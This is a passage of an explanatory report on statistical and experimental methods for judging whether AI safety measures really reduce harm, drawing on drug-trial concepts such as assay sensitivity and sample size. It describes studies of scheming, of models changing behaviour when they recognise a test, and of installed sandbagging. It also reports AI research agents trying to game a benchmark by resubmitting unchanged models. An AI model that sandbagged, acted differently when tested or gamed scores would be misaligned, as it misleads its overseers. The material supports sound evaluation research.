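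Measured harm may fall because a model has become more aware of being tested. This concern is central to a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which tested training against scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that developers or users did not intend. Schoen and colleagues measured covert actions and also intervened on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed the rate of covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). Testers therefore could not credit anti-scheming training with the whole of a fall in covert actions unless they showed that the training had not also made the model more aware of being tested.

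Later studies disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes two of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that reasoning about being tested had little causal effect on the behaviour of open-weight models. Aranguri and Bloom found that it increased refusals in the model Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a set of safety prompts. Both results can be right if the effect depends on the model and the test.

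The effect may also depend on the purpose the model attributes to the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on the FORTRESS prompts. When the model treated a prompt as a test of instruction-following, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. Recognising a test could therefore raise or lower the measured harm rate.

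It is hard to isolate the effect of test awareness by changing a model's internals. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons (individual units in the network) that behaved differently when a model was writing about being tested. Without intervention, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and prompts. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level cut that share to at most 1.4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

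One model, QwQ-32B, also refused less often after this change, but the drop in mentions of tests explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. About half came from losing a part of the neurons' output that contributes directly to refusal. Preserving that part brought back some refusals, while mentions of tests stayed rare. A researcher who saw only that mentions and refusals both fell could easily have concluded that the drop in mentions caused the drop in refusals.

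How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of its awareness of tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A tester who relied on mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

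Methods that read a model's internal activity cannot yet fill this gap. Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, and none worked reliably. The symbol is an imperfect sign of awareness, but it varied strongly with whether the researchers told the model it was being tested.

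Testers can instead give both the treated and the untreated model two matched sets of prompts, one that looks like a typical benchmark and one that looks like ordinary use. In the worked example, the measured harm rate would fall from 1% to 0.5% on the benchmark but stay at 1.25% on prompts that neither model recognised as a test. If a real measure had a similar effect on both sets, awareness of being tested would be a less likely explanation, provided the realistic prompts were harder to recognise as a test.

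Discarding every trial in which a model mentions a test is a weaker check, because it keeps the trials in which the model recognised the test without saying so. Also, if the treated model recognises more tests than the untreated one, more of the obvious tests drop out of its results, and the two models are then compared on different mixtures of prompts.

### Newer models and general progress

Evaluation awareness can increase without any new safety measure. According to Bharadwaj, OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 had the same training data and differed only in additional training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that this extra training, which was reinforcement learning, roughly doubled mentions of being tested. If answers that include such mentions tend to be safer, a newer release can score better on safety tests even though its safety data have not changed.

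Newer models can also be safer because they are more capable. A model that understands requests better may notice a harmful purpose that an older model missed, and may follow the same safety rules more accurately. In 2024, Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general improvements in capabilities as progress in safety. Their criticism applies to any developer who adds a safety measure to a new model and compares that model only with the previous one.

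Suppose three successive releases had harm rates of 4%, 2% and 1%, all with the same safety training. The fourth release adds a new safety measure and has a harm rate of 0.5%. The rate halved, but it had also halved in each of the previous two releases, so the new measure may have contributed nothing.

The best check is to train or run the fourth model without the new measure. If that is too expensive, testers can see whether harm fell as much in other models that gained similar abilities without the measure. This is weaker evidence because the other models differ in many ways, but it can show whether the fall is unusual. Testers can also check how closely safety scores and general ability vary together across many models. If the relationship is close, a better safety score alone is poor evidence for the new measure, although the relationship does not prove that ability causes safety.

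### Before and after in a deployed product

When a company updates a product, it often compares harm rates before and after the update. This comparison reflects real use instead of a benchmark, but the users and the other safeguards may also have changed.

OpenAI published comparisons of this kind for ChatGPT in October 2025. It had updated GPT-5, the default model, to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health clinicians. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often responses fell short of OpenAI's own standard. The table also gives results from an automated test and from clinicians' comparisons of responses in difficult conversations.

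| Subject | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Responses meeting the standard in the automated test, earlier GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

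The results from all three methods suggest improvement, and the automated test compared two versions of GPT-5 directly. This is considerably better evidence than a single score for the new model, but it is still difficult to say how much the update itself improved responses in real use.

The clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures also include any improvements already present in the first release of GPT-5. Even so, they found smaller reductions than the automated test, in which failures fell by 89%, 61% and 94%. OpenAI used written guides to sensitive conversations both to train the model and to test it, so the automated test may have rewarded close agreement with those guides more than the clinicians did. GPT-4o may also have responded better than the earlier GPT-5 to some of these conversations. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves,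 reaching the same verdict in 71–77% of cases.

Other safeguards changed at about the same time as the model. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and that parental controls would arrive within a month. On September 28, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as writing that tests of the new routing system had begun. The updated model went live on October 3 (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). OpenAI attributed the 65% reduction for self-harm and suicide to the additional safeguards and the improved model together, so that figure does not isolate the effect of the model update.

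The people using ChatGPT may also have changed. OpenAI published its results on October 27, so the period after the update was at most 24 days. If fewer people started difficult conversations during those weeks, or people phrased them differently, the rate of poor responses could have fallen even if the model had not improved. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change as users' behaviour changed.

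A change in definitions can have the same effect. Suppose a company finds 1,000 sensitive conversations and judges 100 of the responses poor, a rate of 10%. It then broadens its definition, which adds 1,000 milder conversations with 10 poor responses. The rate is now 5.5%, although the model has not changed. OpenAI said that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and methods were still developing. A company can avoid this problem by applying the new definition to the old conversations.

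Rare conversations are also hard to detect accurately. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector found every such message and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, about ten of every eleven flagged messages would be false alarms. A small change in the detector could then greatly change the mix of conversations the company checks for poor responses.

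Measured harm can also fall because of regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for being extreme to be less extreme the next time. Suppose 10,000 prompts each have a 1% chance of producing a harmful output. About 100 will do so on the first attempt. If testers keep only those 100 and send them to the same model again, about one will produce harm. If they had added a safety measure before the second attempt, they might credit it with a 99% reduction even if it had no effect. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the fall would usually be smaller, but some of it would still be due to chance.

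OpenAI chose difficult cases for its automated tests because they were likely to produce undesired responses. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it can bias a comparison in two ways if the earlier model helped determine which cases counted as difficult. First, part of the fall may come from luck in that model's first responses. Sending it the cases again removes this part. Second, the cases may target that model's particular weaknesses, and they will still do so when sent again. Chang and colleagues found that even models trained in the same way can fail on different prompts. Testers can avoid both biases by choosing the prompts without using either model's results.

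A company can keep the mix of users fixed by giving the same recorded conversations to the old and new versions of a model. OpenAI compared responses with and without a later measure called safety summaries. In everyday chats, it found broadly comparable responses and no meaningful user preference, which is evidence that the measure did not make ordinary answers worse. But a company cannot learn from recorded conversations how users would have reacted to a different response, or whether the rest of the conversation would have become safer.

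A randomised holdout can measure this in real use. The company randomly selects some users to keep the old version for a few weeks while the rest receive the new one. It applies the same definitions, detectors and judges to both groups over the same period. It assigns whole accounts, instead of randomising each request as in the earlier filter example, so that users don't switch versions in the middle of a conversation.

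Such groups would have to be large. By OpenAI's estimates, a group of one million weekly users would include about 700 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Withholding a promising safeguard from people in these groups is hard to justify, especially if earlier tests have shown a large benefit.

A staggered release is easier to defend when a company cannot give everyone the update at once. The company can randomly choose which groups of users receive it first, then compare them with the groups still waiting. Suppose the rate of poor responses falls from 10% to 4% in the groups with the update, and from 10% to 7% in the waiting groups over the same weeks. If the company looked only at the updated groups before and after the release, it would attribute the whole fall of 6 percentage points to the update. The fall in the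 waiting groups suggests that 3 of those points would have come without it.

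## What can a test show if the untreated model almost never fails?

Even with the right baseline, matched control arms and an accurate judge, a comparison can fail to show whether a safety measure works. If the untreated model responds safely to all 1,000 test requests, the baseline is at a ceiling and the treated model can't do better. A measure that would prevent every harmful output then gets the same score as one that does nothing. The running example is close to this ceiling, since no measure can lower its 1% harm rate by more than 1 percentage point.

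### Assay sensitivity

Medical researchers face this difficulty when they compare a new drug with an established one. Suppose 60% of depressed patients recover on each drug. The new drug may be as effective as the old one, or 60% of these patients might have recovered without either. The international guideline ICH E10, published in the US as FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

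A superiority trial tests whether a new drug is better than a placebo or another drug. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is at most slightly worse than an established drug. Researchers decide in advance how much worse is acceptable, and this margin can't exceed the smallest benefit that the established drug reliably has over placebo. Suppose that benefit is at least 10 percentage points, and the trial rules out that the new drug is 10 or more points worse than the established one. The new drug must then be better than placebo, provided the established drug had its usual benefit in this trial, because a placebo could also pass if the established drug did nothing for these patients.

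*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention trials, treats this as a real danger. It cites an analysis in which about 21% of patients on placebo improved by at least half, though the share varied widely between trials.

If a trial has low assay sensitivity, researchers will therefore miss an effective drug in a superiority trial and may accept an ineffective one in a non-inferiority trial. Finding a difference between two treatments shows that the trial can detect one, but if researchers find no difference, they need other evidence that the trial could have detected it.

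The FDA guideline lists several things that can hide a difference. Patients may not take the drug, may not have the disease, or may take other medicines that limit the possible response. They may also get better on their own, "leaving no room for further drug-induced improvement". All of these have counterparts in tests of language models. Harmless prompts that sound harmful are like patients without the disease, a filter left on in both arms is like another medicine, and a model that already refuses almost everything is like patients who recover on their own.

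The guideline also warns that researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to run a careful trial than those who hope to find one, because carelessness tends to hide differences. Similarly, a developer who wants to show that a cheaper filter is as safe as the current one has less reason to test them on hard prompts, because easy prompts make the two filters look alike.

Failing to find a difference between two treatments does not show that they are equivalent. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* describes a review of 88 papers from 1992 to 1996 that claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers declared the treatments equivalent after a test for superiority failed. Only 23% set a limit on the acceptable difference and tested against it.

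### Remedies from drug trials

The most direct remedy is a three-arm trial, in which some patients receive the new drug, some the established drug and some a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial can detect an effective treatment, so a poor result for the new drug is informative. *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* points out that without a placebo arm, researchers can't use the trial's own data to show that it has this ability, called assay sensitivity.

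A tester can compare an untreated model, the same model with an established safety measure, and the same model with a new one. Suppose their harm rates are 20%, 5% and 5%. The test can detect an effect, and the new measure reduced harm as much as the established one. If the rates are 20%, 5% and 20%, the test can still detect an effect, but the new measure didn't produce one. If all three rates are 0%, even the established measure shows no benefit, so the test can't distinguish a measure that works from one that doesn't. Including the established measure reveals this problem but doesn't make the test better able to detect an effect.

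A test may detect large differences in safety but miss small ones. *Current methods and challenges for acute pain clinical trials* explains the terms that pain researchers use for this. A trial has downside sensitivity if a low dose beats placebo, and upside sensitivity if a high dose beats a low dose. A set of openly harmful requests may easily distinguish a helpful-only model from a safety-trained one, yet fail to distinguish two safety-trained models. A tester who claims that a new measure improves on existing safety training needs a test with upside sensitivity.

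When a placebo arm is impossible, researchers can rely on historical evidence that similar trials have regularly distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones. This works well for many infections, where far more patients recover with treatment than without it, but badly for depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies. Many trials have shown that the standard drugs for these conditions work, but others find no clear difference between the same drugs and placebo, often because patients on placebo also improve a lot.

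Past evidence applies only if the new trial resembles the old ones. The FDA guideline gives the example of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Old trials measured the drugs' benefit, but hospitals have since adopted procedures to reopen arteries, which might change how much the drugs add. Similarly, a benchmark that separated good safety measures from bad ones on older models may no longer do so on a new model that refuses nearly every request in it. Before relying on the benchmark's past results, a tester should check that the new untreated model still fails about as often as the old ones did.

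In a randomised withdrawal trial, researchers randomly assign patients who are already taking a drug either to continue or to switch to placebo, and see whether the groups diverge. They can return patients to treatment as soon as symptoms reappear, which limits the time patients spend ill without treatment.

A company could do the same with a filter by switching it off for randomly chosen accounts and switching it back on for any account that receives a harmful output. If harm doesn't increase, the company has some evidence that it doesn't need the filter for the requests it currently gets. But people who want harmful outputs may change their requests once they learn the filter is off. The company also can't withdraw safety training this way, for the same reasons that stripped models were an imperfect baseline.

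Withdrawing a treatment can make it look more useful than it was. A patient's body may have adapted to a drug that no longer helps, so that stopping it makes the illness worse. The guideline therefore recommends tapering the dose slowly. A model could similarly depend on a system prompt if its developer always trained it with that prompt in place. Removing the prompt might then leave the model less safe than if it had never had one.

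The other artefact comes from the choice of patients. People still taking a drug are mostly those who benefited from it and could tolerate it, so the measured effect may be larger than in patients generally. A company that withdraws a filter only from products where it seemed to work well will overestimate the filter's effect for the same reason.

### What each combination of results permits

A tester who compares an untreated and a treated model on the same prompts can get four combinations of results.

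| | Treated model does not fail | Treated model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Untreated model fails** | Evidence that the measure prevents these failures, if the control arms rule out other explanations | The measure does not prevent all the failures. It may still make them rarer, so the tester should compare the rates |
| **Untreated model does not fail** | No evidence of benefit, and no proof of uselessness | Possible evidence that the measure causes harm, though a few failures may be due to chance |

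If the untreated model is always safe on the test prompts, the treated model will also be safe on them whether the measure prevents harm elsewhere or does nothing. So a test in which neither model fails should not change anyone's opinion about the measure's benefit. It does give some evidence that the measure doesn't make the model much more harmful on these prompts, and that evidence gets stronger with more trials.

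When the untreated model almost never fails, a safety measure can matter a great deal even if a test shows no benefit. For example, Maini and colleagues' safety pretraining made no visible difference in the finished assistants but a large one after further training on mathematics.

If the treated and untreated models both almost never fail, that does not even show that they are safe unless the test can detect harm. The prompts may be too mild to make any model produce harmful outputs, or the judge may miss the harm. The FDA guideline discusses the same problem with drug side effects. If a side effect is equally rare with a drug and a placebo, researchers need to know that they would have noticed more cases had there been any. The trial should therefore ordinarily include, as a positive control, a drug known to cause the side effect.

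For language models, a helpful-only model can serve as the positive control for the prompts, and outputs that people have already judged harmful can serve as the positive control for the judge. Suppose a helpful-only model produces harmful outputs for 80% of the prompts and the untreated model produces none. This shows that the prompts can elicit harm and supports the claim that the untreated model is safe on them, but it leaves the new measure no room to improve safety. If the judge flags no harmful outputs from the helpful-only model either, the tester needs different prompts, a better judge, or both.

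### Making the baseline fail

Testers can raise the untreated model's harm rate by using harder prompts, such as ones that disguise the purpose of a request, spread it over several turns, or come from published collections of jailbreaks. A measure that prevents half of all harmful outputs lowers a 1% harm rate by 0.5 percentage points and a 40% rate by 20, and the larger drop is far easier to detect. But a measure may prevent a different share of failures on hard prompts than on plain ones, so testers should report the results for each separately.

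Prompts can also be too hard. If every attack succeeds against both models, a weak but real improvement may not show up. Testing several levels of difficulty makes it more likely that, on at least one level, the models fail sometimes but not always.

Attacks developed against the untreated model give the treated model an unfair advantage, since the two may have different weaknesses. Testers should spend equal effort attacking each model.

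Another approach is to select prompts on which the untreated model is known to fail. Drug researchers do something similar when they take patients who did not respond to an existing treatment and randomly assign them to either a new treatment or the one that failed. If they only compared the new results with the earlier failure, regression to the mean could make the new treatment look better than it is.

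Testers should run both models again on the selected prompts and ignore the screening results. Suppose a set of 10,000 prompts contains 100 on which the untreated model fails half the time, and 9,900 on which it fails once in 200 attempts. Its overall failure rate is about 1%, so a tester who sends each prompt once and keeps those that produce a harmful output will keep about 100. About half of these come from the small group of hard prompts. The rest are mostly prompts on which the model rarely fails but happened to fail during screening.

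In fresh trials, the untreated model fails on these selected prompts about 25% of the time. This is far below the 100% of the screening round but 25 times the original harm rate, so an effect is much easier to detect. A measure that halves the harm rate on every prompt would lower the 25% to about 13%.

Keeping only prompts that produce harm in each of two screening rounds would leave about 25. Nearly all of these would be hard, and their harm rate in fresh trials would be about 50%. The measure would have more room to reduce harm on this smaller set, but results from it would be less informative about other prompts. Even the set of 100 accounts for only about a quarter of the harmful outputs the model would produce on all 10,000 prompts. The rest would come from prompts that happened to get a safe response during screening.

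Fresh trials do not remove the other bias, because the selected prompts still target the weaknesses of the model used for screening. To address this, the tester can include a sham-trained arm in the fresh trials, or screen with a separately trained copy of the untreated model that is left out of the comparison. The tester should also run the treated and untreated models on a random sample of the discarded prompts, to find requests that only the treated model handles unsafely.

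### Ten failures that models already had

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic, started from known failures on a larger scale. It tested whether AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods that make other models behave better. The ten failures included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it was asked to process.

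The researchers looked for small open-weight models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that already had these failures, rather than installing the failures themselves. They accepted a model for a given failure only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark for that failure, where 1 is perfect. A score above 0.9 would leave little to improve, while a score near zero could mean that the model lacked an ability rather than misbehaved. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 usable test cases, and the average was about 200. For each failure, they chose the acceptable model with the most room for improvement, so the study used different models for different failures, such as Gemma-2-2B for deception and Phi-4-mini for jailbreaks.

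Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the remaining gap that training closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training).

In the running example, the share of safe outputs rises from 0.99 to 0.995, so the safety measure closes half the gap to 1. This fraction is unreliable when the baseline is already close to 1. With 200 test cases and a baseline of 0.99, the untreated model fails twice, so a single lucky response closes half the gap. With a baseline of 0.9, it fails 20 times, and one response changes the fraction of the gap closed by 5 percentage points.

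For each failure, five agents worked in parallel until they stopped making progress or reached 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods and trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions, and they could not train the model on a stronger model's answers. Each method's score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left any one benchmark no better than before.

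For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's own summary. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted a single idea without the chance to revise it, while the automated researchers' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the improvement. Some automated researchers tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which accounted for 26 of the 39 confirmed attempts at cheating.

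To guard against such luck, the researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The highest-ranked method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns. The selected methods reduced misbehaviour for almost every failure and conversation length, and improved hidden-benchmark scores on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the results did not generalise.

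This is strong evidence that the methods reduce these failures in models that clearly have them. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the main comparison was with the untrained model rather than a sham-trained one. The trained models may also have lost some ability. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points for five of them. The study's ability check would normally reject a method only for a fall of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The researchers also excluded baselines above 0.9, so the results do not show how much these methods would add to a model that is already 99% safe.

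To leave room for improvement in a much stronger model, the researchers used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained this version, and the best result scored 65% on a Petri test of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise tests more often. The experiment shows what the new training can do for the early version, but not what it would add to the released model.

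### Installing the failure

When a failure is too rare to find in any available model, or too dangerous to wait for, researchers can train a model to misbehave and test whether a safety measure removes the behaviour. Human challenge trials in medicine use a similar method. Researchers deliberately infect volunteers, some of whom have received the vaccine or drug under test. Most of the untreated volunteers can be expected to fall ill, so the trial can show whether the treatment prevents illness.

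Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, used installed failures to examine claims about defences that modify how a model is fine-tuned. Their main experiments trained Gemma-2-2B-it to answer multiple-choice questions worse when the prompt looked like an evaluation than when it looked like ordinary use. Deliberately doing badly in tests is known as sandbagging. They measured the installed gap:

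gap = accuracy in ordinary use − accuracy under evaluation.

A defence is supposed to make this gap smaller than it would be after the same fine-tuning without the defence. Konrad and colleagues argue that a smaller gap on one set of questions is not enough, and they propose four checks.

| Check | Mistake it guards against | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Crediting the defence with noise from a small test | The 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap is entirely below zero |
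| Fresh subjects | Crediting it with an improvement limited to familiar subjects | On new subjects, the gap shrinks by more than two standard errors, calculated in two ways |
| Mechanism | Accepting a wrong account of how it works | The change in the model's weights fits the type of defence claimed |
| Transfer | Generalising from a single task | The gap also shrinks, by a similar amount, on a second task with a usable baseline |

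The reliability check uses 48 questions, each in 20 wordings, which gives 960 responses. Responses to different wordings of the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers resample whole questions when they calculate the confidence interval. Treating every response as independent made the interval less than half as wide in one case, and would make some unproven defences look reliable.

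The mechanism check compares the weight change with the direction that would improve task performance and the direction that would install the gap. A defence that targets the harmful behaviour should reduce movement in the gap direction more than in the task direction, whereas one that only shrinks the whole change should reduce both about equally.

The transfer check returns "undefined" when the baseline gap on the second task is too close to zero to distinguish from noise, or when accuracy is stuck at its minimum or maximum. An undefined result counts as neither a pass nor a failure of the defence. This rule applies the lesson of assay sensitivity, that a defence cannot be credited with success on a task where the baseline shows no usable failure.

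The researchers applied the checks to 46 cells, each one a combination of a training method, its settings, a task and a model. None passed all four checks, but much of that result reflects missing evidence rather than defences that failed. Only one cell had results for all four checks, and the 46 include several baselines and reference runs. The researchers had data for the reliability check on only 14 cells (15 by another count in the paper). Three passed, and all three then failed on fresh subjects.

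The three cells that passed the reliability check all used AC-AdamW, which penalises certain changes to the weights during fine-tuning. In the run that the researchers report in detail, the gap shrank by 15.6 percentage points on the original questions but by only 5.2 points on fresh subjects, short of the 7.4 needed to pass. The weight changes matched the claimed mechanism. Transfer to the second task, which tested sycophancy, was undefined because the baseline for that task had zero accuracy under evaluation.

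In the same run, the gap shrank mostly because the model got worse at ordinary questions. Accuracy in ordinary use fell from 52.9% to 41.0%, a loss of 11.9 points, while accuracy under evaluation rose by only about 3.7 points. The gap is the difference between these two accuracies, so the loss accounts for 11.9 of the 15.6 points by which it shrank. Konrad and colleagues require researchers to report this loss, but it doesn't affect whether a defence passes. A stricter standard would also require accuracy under evaluation to rise.

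The cell with results for all four checks is for SafeLoRA, the method mentioned earlier that adjusts further training to preserve safety. SafeLoRA failed all four, or three under a more generous reading of its claimed mechanism. Its failure on the transfer check is questionable. It reduced the gap by 2.7 points on the original task and 30 points on the second, and failed the check because the reductions differed too much. A large benefit on the second task is odd and worth investigating, but it isn't evidence that the method fails to transfer. The researchers limit their verdict to this one kind of claim on one small model.

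The software returned a pass when run on an invented card that met all four conditions. This positive control shows that the decision rule can return a pass, but it does not show that any real defence can meet the conditions.

### From induced failures to natural ones

A measure that removes an installed failure may do nothing for failures that arise in ordinary training. Konrad and colleagues installed the failure by briefly fine-tuning a model that did not already have it, so any method that keeps the model closer to its original state will tend to weaken the failure. If a model had picked up the same behaviour during pretraining, staying close to its original state would preserve it. The AC-AdamW results fit this concern, since the method roughly halved the weight changes in both directions instead of targeting the harmful one.

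Researchers who induce failures can reply that doing so shows whether a test works, even if it does not show how large the measure's effect on natural failures will be. If a test fails to detect sandbagging in a model that was trained to sandbag, testers have no reason to trust a clean result from another model. When a failure has no natural examples yet, inducing it may be the only way to test the measure. Challenge trials have a similar limitation, because healthy volunteers given a chosen dose of a germ are not typical patients, but researchers still learn from these trials.

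Testers can also vary how they induce the failures, by installing the same behaviour with different data, at different stages of training and in several models. A measure that works against only one method probably undoes something specific to that method. If it works against all of them, the result is more likely to carry over to natural failures, though these could still differ from every version the testers tried.

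The most informative check is to compare natural and induced versions of the same failure. For example, some small models are sycophantic without special training, and researchers can train others to be sycophantic. If a measure's effect on the induced version predicts its effect on the natural one for sycophancy, deception and several other failures, we have more reason to trust induced versions of failures that nobody has yet seen arise naturally. Chen and colleagues studied natural failures and Konrad and colleagues studied induced ones, so neither study made this comparison.

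Natural failures in small models have a similar problem, because they may have different causes from failures in larger models. A model with 2 billion parameters may agree with a false statement because it can't produce the correct answer, while a much larger model may agree even though it can. A measure that trains the small model to check facts would not help the large one. The tests on larger models in Chen and colleagues' study are some evidence against this worry, but only for models that still fail often enough for an improvement to be measurable.

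## How many trials does it take to detect an effect on rare harm?

Even when the untreated model sometimes fails, a tester can miss a real effect by running too few trials. With 200 prompts per arm, the untreated model in the running example would produce about two harmful outputs and the treated model about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of trials needed depends on the size of the effect, and there are several ways to state that size.

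### Four ways to state the same effect

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1% − 0.5% | 0.5 percentage points |
| Ratio | 0.5% ÷ 1% | 0.5 |
| Odds ratio | (0.5 ÷ 99.5) ÷ (1 ÷ 99) | 0.497 |
| Prompts per failure avoided | 1 ÷ 0.005 | 200 |

The difference of half a point makes the measure look trivial, while the ratio of 0.5 makes it look impressive. The ratio would be the same if harm fell from 40% to 20%, or from two in a million to one in a million, though these changes differ greatly in importance.

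The odds of harm are the number of harmful outputs divided by the number of safe ones. The odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the rates when harm is rare, but the two diverge as harm becomes common. If harm falls from 80% to 40%, the rate has halved, but the odds ratio is 0.17. A reader who mistook this for a ratio of rates would think the measure had removed five-sixths of the harm.

The fourth figure is one failure prevented in every 200 requests, but those requests are all harmful test prompts. If only one in 1,000 ordinary requests is like them, and the rest never lead to harm, the measure prevents one failure in every 200,000 ordinary requests. Testers should therefore report both harm rates and the number of trials behind each, so that readers can calculate the other figures.

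### Deriving the sample size

Let p₀ be the untreated harm rate, p₁ the treated rate and n the number of prompts per arm. If the trials are independent, the observed difference varies from one test to the next with a standard error of

√([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n).

A one-sided test at the 5% level declares a reduction when the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the measure does nothing, this happens by luck 5% of the time. For 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold, because a normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.842 standard errors below the true value. The true difference of 0.005 must therefore equal about 2.49 standard errors, which gives

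n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679 prompts per arm.

A two-sided test can also detect an increase in harm. Its threshold is 1.960 standard errors, which raises the required sample to about 4,670 prompts per arm. Safety measures can backfire, so the two-sided test is the better default, and a tester who prefers a one-sided test should say so before seeing the results.

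The required number of prompts rises steeply as harm gets rarer. For a measure that halves the harm rate, the formula gives:

| Harm rate, untreated → treated | Prompts per arm, one-sided | Prompts per arm, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 25% → 12.5% | 117 | 149 |
| 8% → 4% | 433 | 549 |
| 1% → 0.5% | 3,679 | 4,670 |
| 0.1% → 0.05% | about 37,000 | about 47,000 |

In the last two rows, the one-sided test needs enough prompts to produce about 37 failures in the untreated arm. Precision depends mainly on the number of failures, so selecting prompts on which the untreated model fails helps a lot.

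### Most public test sets are too small

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, simulated 8,000 tests of each size to estimate the power of eight public test sets to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power was 22.6% with the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 18.7% with the 400 prompts of HarmBench. The largest set, with 2,100 items, reached 59.3%, but it consists of multiple-choice questions about safety rather than harmful requests. Kaur works for the security firm APIsec, but the mathematics is elementary, as the paper acknowledges, and the formula above gives about 24% for 520 prompts. The 1% harm rate is an assumption, and at 8%, four of the eight sets have adequate power.

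A tester who uses AdvBench would therefore miss a real halving more than three times out of four, and any significant reduction they did find would exaggerate the difference. With 520 prompts per arm, the smallest significant gap on the simple one-sided test is three failures against none, or 0.58 percentage points, while the true difference is 0.5. That test is also unreliable with so few failures. If the measure did nothing, all three failures would land in the untreated arm about one time in eight, so the exact p-value is 0.125. Small tests can also show harm where there is none, such as the false decline in refusals in the 10-prompt probe.

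### What zero failures show

A model with harm rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on its harm rate is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Zero failures in 520 trials gives an upper bound of about 0.57%, and zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%. A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but it does not exclude the treated model's 0.5%. It is very weak evidence against rarer harm, since a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would also produce no failures 59% of the time.

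If neither model fails in 520 trials, each harm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.57%. The measure could be preventing every failure (if the untreated rate is 0.5% and the treated rate is zero), having no effect (if both are 0.1%), or making the model more harmful. The observed ratio of the two rates is zero divided by zero, so the test gives no estimate of what share of failures the measure prevents.

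If the untreated model fails five times or fewer, the reduction in failures can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even if the treated model never fails. An exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.06 for five failures against none, and 0.03 for six against none.

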